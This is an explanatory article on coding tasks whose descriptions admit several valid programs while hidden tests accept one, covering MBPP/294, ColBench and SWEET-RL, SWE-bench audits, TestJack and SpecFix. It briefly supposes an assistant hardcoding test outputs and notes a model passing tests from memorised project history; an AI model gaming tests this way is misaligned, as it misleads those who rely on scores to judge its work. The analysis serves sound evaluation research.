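# Ambiguous coding tasks with several valid interpretations under a single hidden test suite

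## Hidden tests, simulated users and a task with three valid readings

A coding assistant is a language model that writes or changes programs on request. Its developers train and score it largely with automated tests, which run the program it writes from a task description on inputs whose correct results were fixed in advance. The assistant usually never sees these tests. This works well when the description settles what the program has to do, but some descriptions allow more than one correct program, while the tests accept only the one that the task's author happened to write. An assistant can then do competent work and still fail, and when the same tests are used for training, the failure changes how the model behaves afterwards.

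Few researchers have trained models on exactly this kind of task. Much of what we can say about it comes from worked examples and from experiments on related problems, and the distinction between these two sources is important.

### The maximum of a mixed list

MBPP is a collection of 974 short Python exercises that Google Research released with a 2021 paper on program synthesis. Each exercise has a description, a solution and three automated tests. The full description of exercise 294, usually written MBPP/294, is "Write a function to find the maximum value in a given heterogeneous list." A heterogeneous list mixes types of item, such as numbers and text.

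Python has a built-in function for maxima, but it stops with an error as soon as it has to compare a number with a piece of text. So the programmer has to decide what counts as a value. Here are three decisions one could make:

- **Number reading:** ignore the text and return the largest number, with or without a decimal point.
- **Integer reading:** ignore everything except whole numbers and return the largest of those.
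- **Text reading:** treat every item as text and return the one that comes last in character order, where digits come before letters.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses the exercise as its motivating example and lists nearly the same three candidates. Running the three programs by hand on a few small lists shows where their outputs differ.

| Input | Number reading | Integer reading | Text reading |
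|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 7.5, 'b'] | 7.5 | 3 | 'b' |
| [3, 5, 'b'] | 5 | 5 | 'b' |
| [3, 2.5, 'b'] | 3 | 3 | 'b' |
| [7.5, 'b'] | 7.5 | error | 'b' |
| [9, 10] | 10 | 10 | 9 |

On [3, 7.5, 'b'] all three disagree. On [3, 5, 'b'] the number reading and the integer reading both return 5, and nobody who looked only at that result could tell which program had produced it. Nor is it enough to put a decimal number somewhere in the list, as the row with 2.5 shows. The two readings come apart only when some decimal number in the list exceeds every integer in it. (The last row is a reminder that the text reading is odd even on plain integers: as text, "9" comes after "10".)

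A valid reading is an interpretation that a competent engineer could defend after studying everything the assistant can see. The number reading easily meets that standard because 7.5 is a larger value than 3. The text reading is harder to defend, although it is the only one that gives every item in the list a value. The integer reading, which is the one the author wrote, is perhaps the hardest to get from the sentence.

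### Which reading the tests accept

The reference solution, meaning the program that the task's author supplied as correct, keeps the items that Python classes as integers and returns the largest. The three original tests are these:

- ['Python', 3, 2, 4, 5, 'version'] must give 5.
- ['Python', 15, 20, 25] must give 25.
- ['Python', 30, 20, 40, 50, 'version'] must give 50.

The text reading returns a word each time and fails all three tests. The number reading and the integer reading both pass all three, because no list here contains a decimal number. A program that returns the last integer in the list without comparing anything also passes, because the last integer in each test is the largest.

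According to Richter and Papadakis, the developer tests show that the task was about the largest integer. The three original tests don't show this; only the reference solution does. However, they graded programs on MBPP+, a version with more tests that covers 378 of the exercises. The EvalPlus project, which produced it, advertises "35x more tests" than the original, or roughly a hundred per exercise if each began with three. According to the *MBPP-Plus* documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation tool that runs MBPP+, the additional tests were generated automatically by language models and by mutating existing inputs.

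Automatically generated inputs need expected results, and the reference solution is the obvious source. If a generated list contains a decimal number above every integer, the reference solution skips that number, the test records the smaller integer as correct, and the number reading fails. Richter and Papadakis report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the number reading trial after trial, and they count its answer as incorrect, although it could not have failed on the three original tests. The enlarged suite therefore very likely contains such a list. This is an inference from their account, but it is hard to see how else the answer could have been marked incorrect.

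The exclusion of decimals such as 7.5 may not have been deliberate. One of w3resource's *Python* exercises asks for the maximum and minimum of a heterogeneous list, with the same integer filter and the list from the first MBPP test. It is unclear which came first. Whoever wrote the filter may have used an integer check to skip the words "Python" and "version" without considering decimals. If so, the additional tests turned an unintended detail of one solution into a requirement.

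The exercise has three valid readings if the assistant sees only the description, and only two if it also sees the original assertions. Even one of the three assertions gives it good reason to drop the text reading, but none of them helps it choose between the number and integer readings. In EvalScope's setup, the model receives test assertions together with the description.

### Readings and distinguishing inputs, defined

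Richter and Papadakis give a compact notation for all this. Let *d* be a task description. They write *I(d)* for the set of programs that *d* admits, one for each interpretation, and *P\** for the program the author intended, which is a member of *I(d)*. A description is underspecified when *I(d)* has more than one member. For MBPP/294, with the description alone,

*I(d)* = {*P*_number, *P*_integer, *P*_text}, and *P\** = *P*_integer.

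Now take a set of inputs *T*. Two programs *P* and *P′* are equivalent on *T* if they return the same result for every input in it:

*P* ≡_T *P′* if and only if *P(x)* = *P′(x)* for all *x* in *T*.

A distinguishing input for *P* and *P′* is any *x* for which *P(x)* ≠ *P′(x)*. In the example, the list [3, 7.5, 'b'] distinguishes every pair of readings, while [3, 5, 'b'] distinguishes the text reading from the other two but not those two from each other.

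A test suite consists of inputs *x* from *T*, each with the expected result *P\*(x)*. It rejects a rival reading *P′* exactly when *T* contains a distinguishing input, one on which *P′* and *P\** disagree. So the suite selects *P\** from among the valid readings only if *T* contains such an input for each rival that behaves differently. With *k* readings, *k* − 1 well-chosen inputs always suffice, and one may be enough. The three original tests of MBPP/294 do not distinguish *P*_number from *P*_integer. Adding the input [3, 7.5, 'b'], with 3 as the expected result, makes *P*_integer the selected reading, the only valid one that the tests accept.

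A description can be ambiguous without its tests favoring one reading. If the description allows two programs and the suite has no input on which they differ, both pass and the ambiguity doesn't affect the score. It matters only when the suite includes an input that separates them. Engineers normally add tests to make grading more reliable, and mostly they succeed. For example, a hundred varied lists would surely catch the program that returns the last integer. But when the description is ambiguous and the expected results come from one solution, each additional test is another chance to reject a program that correctly implements a different reading.

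Equivalence is always relative to the inputs one has tried. Two programs may agree on a thousand lists and differ on the next, so a designer who wants to know whether a task has several readings has to find an input that separates them. For their checks with generated inputs, Richter and Papadakis follow a common recipe in two stages. A language model first proposes inputs from the description, including typical cases, boundary conditions and edge cases. A program then varies these inputs while preserving their types: it changes the sign of an integer, the length or content of a list, a few characters of a string. On MBPP/294 the second stage may well add nothing. If every item keeps its type, no amount of variation turns 5 into 7.5, and the separating list appears only if the language model thought of decimal numbers to begin with. (In their main experiments Richter and Papadakis avoid the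 problem by using the inputs from each benchmark's own tests.)

The same notation can describe semantic collapse, in which a model's repeated samples all behave alike even though the task has several valid readings.

### Hidden tests and terminal reward

The hidden test suite is the set of tests that determine success and that the assistant never sees. The tests are hidden because an assistant that could read them all might write a function that passes by recognising the three lists above and returning 5, 25 and 50, but is useless for any other list.

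For a small exercise like MBPP/294, the suite is just a set of inputs and expected results. Much practical work, though, involves changing an existing program, and for those tasks designers commonly use two kinds of test. Some tests fail on the old code and must pass once the change is made correctly. Others already pass on the old code and must keep passing, so that they catch changes that break something else.

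Suppose a library already contains the maximum function, and a user reports that it crashes on lists containing text. One test, which the fix must make pass, might check that ['Python', 3, 5] gives 5, while another, which must keep passing, might check that [2, 9] still gives 9. Different readings of the report will mostly produce different results on tests of the new behaviour, since the old code did not support it at all. Tests of the old behaviour are often already in the project's files, where the assistant can read them and sometimes use them to settle which reading is right. For example, an existing test in which [3, 7.5] gives 7.5 would rule out the integer reading.

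The most common scoring method gives the assistant 1 if its program passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. The assistant receives this single score, called a terminal reward, at the end of the episode (the whole attempt). A program that follows the number reading but fails on one list out of a hundred gets 0, the same score as a program that fails to run.

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train a model. The model attempts a task many times with some randomness in its choices. Each attempt receives a number, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. Suppose the hidden suite for MBPP/294 includes [3, 7.5, 'b'] with 3 as its expected result. An attempt that checks for integers scores 1, an attempt that checks for numbers of any kind scores 0, and the adjustment favours the integer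 check. Because the algorithm receives only the score, it would make the same adjustment if the program that scored 0 had a bug. This follows from how the reward works, but the size of the effect in a real training run would have to be measured.

### Training with a simulated user: ColBench

In the setups described so far, the assistant could not ask anyone questions. Some training setups supply a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person who wants the program and answers questions about it. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, ColBench (Collaborative Agent Benchmark). Half of it covers web page design, and the other half, called backend programming, is the part relevant to hidden tests.

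In each episode, the assistant receives a high-level description of a Python function of up to 50 lines, along with its signature (its name and inputs). The description omits many details, such as which conditions the function should consider and how it should handle edge cases, and the assistant can ask about them. The simulated user can see the reference code, which the assistant cannot, and answers with a brief explanation in ordinary language, but may not write code. The conversation ends when the assistant submits a final solution or after 10 rounds. The reward is 1 if the program passes all ten hidden unit tests and 0 otherwise.

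Under these rules, an assistant given MBPP/294 could ask whether decimal numbers count. The simulated user would look at the reference code, find the integer check, and answer that only integers do. The assistant would then write code for that reading and receive the reward. Without conversation, it would have had to guess. The answer is slightly artificial, however, because it comes from a line of code. A person who wanted the function might have said that of course 7.5 counts, or might never have considered the matter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the desired product, but they defend the clear reference as a reasonable assumption that makes the simulation more reliable. It does make the simulation more reliable, but it also means that the assistant practises on a user whose knowledge and habits differ from those of real people.

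Zhou and colleagues generated the tasks by prompting Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to write a function, a high-level description and unit tests, with an excerpt of internet text as inspiration. They kept a task only if the function passed its own tests. This gave 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks, and they inspected the test tasks by hand.

That filter shows only that the reference code and the tests agree with each other. The description and the user's answers could still allow more than one defensible program, and the tests could still depend on details nobody would think to ask about. For example, a version of MBPP/294 with [3, 7.5, 'b'] among its tests would pass the filter. Zhou and colleagues describe no other check for the 10,000 training tasks, so some 0s in training may not mark real mistakes.

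### SWEET-RL and its result

A second difficulty, which researchers call credit assignment, is working out which turns were responsible for the result when the reward arrives only at the end of a conversation. If a ten-round conversation ends in a 0, the assistant may have asked a pointless question in round two, or asked all the right questions and then made a mistake in the code. Zhou and colleagues write the total reward as a sum over turns, Σ r(*o_t*, *a_t*, *c*), where *o_t* is the conversation up to turn *t*, *a_t* is the assistant's reply and *c* is information the assistant cannot see, here the reference code. In backend programming, every term of that sum is zero except possibly the last.

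Their training method, SWEET-RL, gets around this with a critic, a second model that scores individual turns and is allowed to see the reference code during training. It learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. Write *A(o_t, a_t, c)* for the critic's score of a turn. Training minimises

−log σ( β Σ *A(o_t⁺, a_t⁺, c)* − β Σ *A(o_t⁻, a_t⁻, c)* ),

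where the plus signs mark the better conversation, the minus signs mark the worse one, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In effect, the turns of the better conversation must add up to a higher score than the turns of the worse one. The score of a turn is itself built from the critic's word predictions: it measures how much more probable the critic finds the reply than a frozen copy of the starting model does, averaged over the reply's tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes). Once the critic is ready, the assistant produces 16 candidate replies for a turn, the critic ranks them, and a standard method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, makes a reply from the top half more probable and a reply from the bottom half less probable. The assistant never sees the reference code at any stage. All of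 this ran on 15,000 conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected beforehand, so the training needed no new exchanges with a simulated user.

They used the method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the one that wrote the tasks, and compared the results with those from simpler training methods and from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. These are the main results for backend programming.

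| System in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues | Hidden tests passed | Tasks with all 10 tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering at once | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 27.6% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, in conversation, no further training | 34.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on its successful conversations | 40.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on whole conversations | 48.0% | 34.4% |
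| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL | 56.8% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o, in conversation | 54.6% | 40.4% |

Letting the models talk to the simulated user produces the largest gain. Without any training, the small model rises from 6.9% to 22.4% and GPT-4o from 16.2% to 40.4%. SWEET-RL then brings the small model level with GPT-4o, six percentage points ahead of DPO on whole conversations.

The critic's access to the reference code seems to matter a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the code, the success rate fell to 31.2%, below that of plain DPO. The method also needs a fair amount of data, and with only 3,000 training samples it did worse than DPO. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the method raised success from 35.0% to 45.6%, while DPO reached 41.8%, so the gain is not limited to one small model.

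These results serve their purpose well. They come from models that were current in early 2025, and better assistants would no doubt score higher today. They measure success at recovering a particular hidden function with the help of a user who can look it up. For most of the details that a ColBench description omits, the simulated user can see the answer. That is easier than a case where two programs are both defensible and nobody has chosen between them.

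After training with SWEET-RL, the model passes 56.8% of the hidden tests but completes only 40.4% of the tasks, so a fair number of its programs must pass some tests and fail others. Some of those programs presumably contain ordinary bugs. Others may implement a sensible function that differs from the reference on one or two inputs, as the number reading does on [3, 7.5, 'b']. Both kinds of program receive a terminal reward of 0 and count as failures in the success rate.

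## How genuine ambiguity differs from missing information and overly strict tests

A terminal reward of 0 can result from an ordinary bug or from a reading of the task that the tests reject. The tests may also cover a feature that the description leaves out, import a function whose name the assistant could not have known, or contradict the description. A competent program fails in each of these last three cases, and researchers often call most of them "underspecified".

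These cases differ in what the assistant could have done to pass the tests. It can find a project's conventions by reading the project's code. If a task has two valid readings, it has a fair chance of picking the one the tests accept, but it has almost no chance of guessing an arbitrary function name. Two training sets that produce the same number of zero scores might therefore teach quite different things, though this is conjecture.

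### Six questions about one disputed check

One task can have several defects, so it helps to examine each check (one thing that a hidden test verifies) separately. A reviewer can start with the programs that implement a sensible interpretation of the description, then go through these questions in order and stop at the first yes.

1. Do the hidden tests accept all of these programs? Then any choice that remains is freedom the tests never observe. If they reject one, take the check on which it fails.
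2. Does the description, or anything else the assistant can see, require a result that the check rejects? Then the prompt contradicts the tests.
3. Does nearby code, an existing test or the project's documentation decide the matter in favour of the check? Then repository conventions settle the doubt, and the program that failed was wrong.
4. Does the check depend on an implementation detail that the task never stated? Then the test is overly strict.
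5. Does every valid reading of the description fail the check? Then there is missing information: somebody knew of a requirement and left it out.
6. Does one valid reading pass and another fail? Then the ambiguity is genuine.

It matters that repository conventions come before strictness, because a project may name its functions so consistently that an engineer could work out a new function's name. A test that imports the function by that name would then be fair.

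Missing information and genuine ambiguity are the hardest pair to tell apart because, in a loose sense, every ambiguous task is also missing information about which reading the tests accept. A task is genuinely ambiguous if a reader could have arrived at the required program from the description and defended it. In MBPP/294, the exercise about the largest value in a mixed list, a reader could defend the integer reading, and a program that follows it passes. If a description instead asked for a discount on "large orders" and the reference solution started the discount at 250 dollars, nobody could defend 250 over 200 or 300 from those words, so the number would be missing information. Real tasks fall between these examples, and a reviewer still has to judge which interpretations are sensible.

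### Hard cases

SWE-bench is a 2023 benchmark whose tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task pairs an issue (a user's report of a problem) from one of 12 Python projects with the pull request (a proposed code change) that solved it. The assistant receives the issue and the code from before the change, and the tests from the pull request serve as hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks, after a manual review.

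One of the 500 tasks, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. A user complains that the tool ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what type a value should have. The pull request added a function called `get_annotation`, and its tests import that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, so many valid solutions fail with an import error, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out. The test is overly strict because the function's name doesn't affect the diagram the user wanted.

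But the same issue leaves open how the diagram should show the type. The user's example has the hint `str`, with `None` as the default value, and the user would like to see "something like" `a : String`. The diagram could print `str`, as in the code, or `String`, as in the request, and it could also show that the value may be empty. Unless the tool's existing labels settle this, an engineer could defend more than one answer. The import error stops the test file before it compares any output, so the choice doesn't affect the score for most solutions, but it might if a designer removed the import.

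The tests for sympy-18199, another of the 500, also require something that the issue does not mention. The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy, a mathematics library, finds numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The issue clearly reports that the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The pull request also closed two other issues and extended the function to composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime). OpenAI found that models often fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues. No reading of the issue includes those other repairs, so every valid reading fails. The task is therefore missing information, which is in the two other issues that the assistant never receives.

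The next example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks. A method called `to_markdown()` has to turn an entry in a table of contents into a line of text. The prompt prescribes the exact spacing and gives an example line with one space before the first vertical bar, while the hidden tests expect two. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the mismatch. It is tempting to call the tests overly strict, since a single space seems such a small thing. Yet the prompt itself makes spacing part of the job, so a test may reasonably check it. The trouble is that the test checks for the wrong number of spaces. An assistant that follows the prompt fails, so the prompt contradicts the tests. (Many text formats collapse repeated spaces, and perhaps the second space disappeared when somebody copied the example. That is a guess.)

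Some tasks are both ambiguous and tested too strictly. In scikit-learn-14520, from the original SWE-bench, a user notices that the `copy` option of a text-processing class has no effect and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" An engineer could make the option work or declare it obsolete. The project's maintainers declared it obsolete, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) prints the test that came with their change. The test requires a deprecation warning, which tells programmers that an option will soon disappear, in the exact words the maintainers had settled on in a discussion that the assistant cannot see. The task is genuinely ambiguous because the test requires a warning, which fits only one of the two valid readings. The test is also overly strict, because an assistant that chooses that reading still fails if it words the warning differently.

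HumanEval/154 is harder to classify. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python exercises, and number 154 asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. A rotation moves letters from the front to the back, so "abc" becomes "bca". In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the reference solution returns True when the word to look for is empty, and that a reading which returns False is also plausible. Python treats the empty text as part of every text, which supports True, but one could say that an empty text is not a word and that there is nothing to find. A common way of writing the program also returns False, because a loop that tries one rotation per letter tries none when there are no letters.

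The case for True is stronger, since the exercise covers the word itself as well as its rotations, but an engineer could defend False. The exercise is genuinely ambiguous if the hidden tests include an empty word. Without that test, both programs pass, so the same description can belong to either category depending on one test.

### TestJack's nested sets

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, give a notation that makes this dependence precise. Their system, TestJack, examines programs that have already passed a benchmark and looks for requirements they violate. It rests on three sets of behaviour:

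- *B(T₀)* is the behaviour that the official tests assert.
- *B(P)* is the behaviour that the prompt requires, whether it states the requirement or only implies it.
- *B(G)* is all the behaviour of the reference solution.

Yao and colleagues assume that every task is well formed, by which they mean

*B(T₀)* ⊆ *B(P)* ⊆ *B(G)*.

The tests check only what the prompt requires. The reference solution does everything the prompt requires, but it also makes choices the prompt leaves open, as any program must. Yao and colleagues call these choices incidental.

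The first inclusion is a strong assumption. Benchmark builders normally confirm that the reference solution passes its own tests, but this guarantees only that *B(T₀)* lies within *B(G)*. A suite that meets this condition can still break the first inclusion. A piece of behaviour here is an input together with its result, and the prompt requires a result only if every valid reading returns it. So if *x* is a distinguishing input for the reference solution *P\** and another valid reading, the prompt does not require the result *P\*(x)*, and the pair (*x*, *P\*(x)*) lies in *B(G)* but outside *B(P)*. If someone adds *x* to the tests with the reference solution's answer, the pair also belongs to *B(T₀)*, and the first inclusion fails. In MBPP/294, the list [3, 7.5, 'b'] with the expected result 3 is such a pair.

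Ambiguity is only one way to break the first inclusion. The import of `get_annotation` and the tests for composite moduli also break it. The table-of-contents task breaks both inclusions because the prompt requires one space and the reference solution writes two. A contradiction always breaks both if the reference solution passes the tests, so reviewers can recognise one this way.

Yao and colleagues recognize that the first inclusion can fail, but they exclude tasks where it does, reasoning that these tasks need repair and that judging individual programs cannot help. They study the gap between the prompt and the tests. In TestJack, one language-model agent reads a passing program, writes new tests for requirements the program may have missed, and keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. A second agent decides from the prompt alone whether the new test is legitimate. TestJack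 found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing programs (34.4%) on five benchmarks violate a requirement.

### The 29 DeepSWE tasks

Sometimes a new test fails a program that isn't wrong. Yao and colleagues use the evaluated models' results to identify these cases. They say that a model skips a requirement if most of its passing programs fail the new test for it. They call a requirement ambiguous if the prompt never states it and more than half of the models skip it, and they call a prompt underspecified if it has at least one ambiguous requirement.

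By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE (25.7%) have underspecified prompts, even though engineers wrote the tasks from scratch and meant the tests to accept any correct implementation. In smaller samples from two other benchmarks, 3 of 13 tasks and 2 of 2 had underspecified prompts by the same rule.

Yao and colleagues describe two of the 29 in detail. One concerns a window that displays a growing log. The prompt requires a flag, `is_following_end`, but never defines it. The flag could be true whenever the user is looking at the end of the log, or only when automatic scrolling is also on. These readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, but the official tests check the flag's initial state only with automatic scrolling on. The reference solution follows the stricter reading. All 30 programs that Yao and colleagues audited follow the looser reading and pass the official tests,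 but all 30 failed a new test that the researchers ran with automatic scrolling off.

The other task adds alerts to a program that monitors whether websites are up. After two successful checks in a row, a site counts as recovered, and the program returns a record that includes the number of consecutive successes. The reference solution resets this number before creating the record, so the record contains 0. In all seven audited programs, the number is 2. The prompt includes a reset rule for a different counter but not for this one. The official tests check the rest of the record but not this number.

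In both tasks the reference solution follows one interpretation that no official test checks, so the ambiguity does no harm until somebody adds tests, as probably happened with MBPP/294. TestJack's cheaper version, which samples a few programs per task and runs every test it finds on all the other programs for that task, gives some idea of the scale of the problem. On DeepSWE it rejected 1,822 of 2,848 passing programs, compared with 1,240 when TestJack examined each program separately. The separate examinations confirmed only about half of the 1,822 rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts.

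The count of 29 may overstate or understate genuine ambiguity. Yao and colleagues themselves warn that a skipped requirement is not necessarily an ambiguous one. Training on tests gives a model no reason to implement what the tests don't check, and many setups instruct the assistant to change as little as possible. Several models may also misread a clear sentence in the same way. The rule can also miss genuine ambiguity. If most models share the author's habits, the rule treats the author's reading as implied by the prompt, and programs that follow another reading count as wrong even if an engineer could defend them.

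A more basic limitation is that TestJack examines only programs that passed the official tests. If those tests reject a valid reading, programs that follow it failed and never entered the audit. So the 29 tasks measure, at best, ambiguity where the official tests accept more than one reading. They don't measure how often hidden tests give a zero to a program that follows a valid reading.

### Three audits by OpenAI

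OpenAI has reviewed SWE-bench and its successors three times. The percentages are well known, but they describe different groups of tasks.

| Audit | Tasks under review | Engineers per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, SWE-bench | 1,699, chosen at random | 3 | 38.3% underspecified, 61.1% with unfair tests, 68.3% removed |
| February 2026, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that a model often failed | at least 6 | 59.4% flawed |
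| July 2026, SWE-bench Pro | 731, of which a filter passed 286 on for closer review | 5 | 27.4% broken according to agents, 34.1% according to engineers |

For the 2024 audit, OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labelled. The developers rated each issue and its tests separately on scales from 0 to 3. Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, an issue gets a 0 if it is clear what a successful solution requires, and a 1 if there are blanks to fill in but "a sensible interpretation" exists. It gets a 2 if it is vague, with "room for ambiguity", and a 3 if it is almost impossible to understand without further information. The developers had to imagine an engineer who could read the code but could not ask questions, and they were not allowed to read the discussion below the issue.

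No point on this scale corresponds to genuine ambiguity. A 2 covers both issues with two precise readings and issues that are just vague. An ambiguous task can also easily get a 0 or a 1. For example, a developer who reads the description of MBPP/294 and immediately thinks of the largest number has a sensible interpretation, and may never notice that there is another.

The scale for the tests has a similar problem, since overly strict tests, missing information, contradictions and genuine ambiguity can all get the same label. A 2 means that the tests may miss perfectly reasonable solutions, and a 3 means that they are too narrow or too broad, or check for something other than what the issue is about. The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as the example of both an issue that deserves a 2 and tests that deserve a 3.

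The figures also depend on how OpenAI combined the three developers' labels. It kept the highest label on each scale and removed a task if either scale reached 2, so one developer's severe label was enough to remove a task. If 38.3% of issues got at least one severe label from three developers, then the average developer gave a severe label to between 12.8% of issues (if no two ever objected to the same one) and 38.3% (if all three always agreed). OpenAI says the filter is probably overzealous, which is sensible when the goal is to choose good tasks. The figures depend just as much on the cut-off. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites the same audit as finding that 76% of issues are at least somewhat underspecified, while 39% are too vague to show what success would look like.

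OpenAI gave 38.3% of tasks a severe label for the issue and 61.1% a severe label for the tests, and removed 68.3% of all tasks. At least 31.1% of tasks must therefore have both labels (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3). These tasks are a natural place to start looking for ambiguous issues whose tests accept a single reading. But missing information produces the same pair of labels, so the size of the overlap doesn't show how many tasks are of each kind.

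In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 remaining tasks, choosing those that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Engineers reviewed the tasks, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The engineers found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were narrow, enforcing specific implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests were wide, checking functionality that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other defects.

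The 59.4% does not generalize to the whole benchmark, because defective tasks are bound to be common among those that a strong model keeps failing. The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. That share already exceeds the 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which also warns that some tasks may remain ambiguous.

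This audit's categories for the 138 tasks include no separate one for genuine ambiguity, although OpenAI says that many descriptions in the original SWE-bench allowed several valid interpretations while the tests covered only one. Given an ambiguous task, one engineer might call the tests narrow because they reject a correct program, and another might call them wide because they check something the description never decided. If the engineers overlooked nothing, the number of genuinely ambiguous tasks among the 138 could be anywhere from 0 to 82.

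We also can't identify ambiguous tasks by looking at which ones models fail. A model that has memorized a project's history can pass tests whose requirements no reader could infer, and its success makes the task look fair. In django-14725, for example, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. The reasoning generated by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

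The July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro came closest to addressing the right question. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts. Agents then investigated each flagged task several times inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and classed 249 as broken. They formed a first opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis.

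OpenAI's four categories are underspecified prompts, overly strict tests, misleading prompts, and tests with low coverage. It defines underspecified prompts as those that omit requirements which the tests enforce and which nobody could reasonably infer. OpenAI gave the agents access to the repository so that they could distinguish underspecification from reasonable ambiguity, which nearby code and conventions can often resolve. But a task that still has two readings after a careful study of the repository then has to count as underspecified, in the same category as tasks like sympy-18199.

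Low coverage lets incomplete solutions pass, so these tasks count as broken for the opposite reason. The engineers named it as the most common defect for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The totals leave out any broken task among the 445 that the filter did not flag. If every model read an ambiguous prompt as its author did, no attempt would fail because of the ambiguity, and the filter would have had less reason to flag the task.

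### Counts that come closer

Another approach is to let a model write many programs for one description and see how they differ. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, define a description as ambiguous if it admits several plausible interpretations, which is close to the definition of genuine ambiguity. To detect it, their system SpecFix samples 20 programs, runs them on generated inputs and groups those that return the same results. If *p_i* is the share of programs in group *i*, the semantic entropy of the sample is

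SE = −Σ *p_i* log *p_i*.

The entropy is zero when all programs behave alike and grows as they spread over more groups. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, classifies a description as ambiguous whenever the entropy is above zero. But programs can differ for reasons other than ambiguity. If 19 programs agree and one has an ordinary bug, the entropy is about 0.2 and ClarifyGPT classifies the description as ambiguous.

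The opposite error also occurs. Jia and colleagues describe a task to remove "repeating" connections from a graph (a set of points with links between them). This could mean removing every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and removing the rest. All 20 programs from the model DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy, so the entropy was zero, but an example in the description clearly showed the other meaning. SpecFix therefore also checks the programs against any examples in the description, and it marked this task for repair. The task would not meet the definition of genuine ambiguity, though, because the assistant could see the example that settled the question.

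SpecFix rewrote 23.93% of the descriptions in MBPP+ and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The share ranged from about 17% to 40%, depending on the model and the collection. Jia and colleagues also asked the models directly to identify ambiguous descriptions and rewrite them. On the same MBPP+ exercises, GPT-4o rewrote 82.54%, DeepSeek-V3 44.44% and Qwen2.5-Coder 36.77%. These percentages vary so much that they reflect differences between the models more than the ambiguity of the exercises.

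A description that several models mark as ambiguous is a better candidate for genuine ambiguity. Dai and colleagues report that the SpecFix analysis found 20 tasks, including HumanEval/154, that every model in the experiment marked as ambiguous. This may be the most useful of these counts, but it still depends on model behavior, and different models can make the same mistakes.

An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows how unsteady such behaviour is. They had the model Qwen3.6-Flash translate HumanEval/154 into logical formulas 30 times. Of the 22 usable formulas, 13 fell into one group that required True for an empty word, and two into a group that required False. The researchers then had the same model translate the same exercise into two artificial notations. Eight of ten formulas required False in one notation, while all ten required True in the other. Anyone who had seen only one of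 these notations would have concluded that the description was fairly clear.

Counting ambiguous tasks more directly would require people to write down two defensible interpretations of a task, find an input for which the two require different outputs, and run a program for each interpretation against the hidden tests.

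## What a single hidden suite rewards: guessing or asking

Even without such a count, we can derive an assistant's expected score on an ambiguous task with a hidden test suite from a few probabilities. The same probabilities give the penalty at which asking a question stops being worthwhile. These derivations depend on assumptions that real training may break. The available experiments concern a related problem, in which a verifier (a program that scores a model's answers) rejects correct answers.

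### The best guess

Take a task with several valid readings and number them. Let *p_i* be the probability that the author of the tests chose reading *i*, given everything the assistant can see. Let *q_i* be the probability that the assistant writes a program for reading *i*. The assistant scores 1 if the two choices agree and 0 if they don't, so its expected reward is

E[*R*] = Σ *q_i* *p_i*.

This is a weighted average of the *p_i*, so it can't exceed the largest *p_i*, and the assistant earns the most by always choosing the most likely reading. With *p* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), always choosing the first reading earns 0.50. An assistant that guesses in the same proportions as the authors earns 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and one that picks at random earns 0.33.

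The reward favours semantic collapse. A model scores higher when all its samples follow the first reading than when they vary and reveal that the description is ambiguous. It also earns nothing for telling the user about the other readings, because the hidden tests only run the program.

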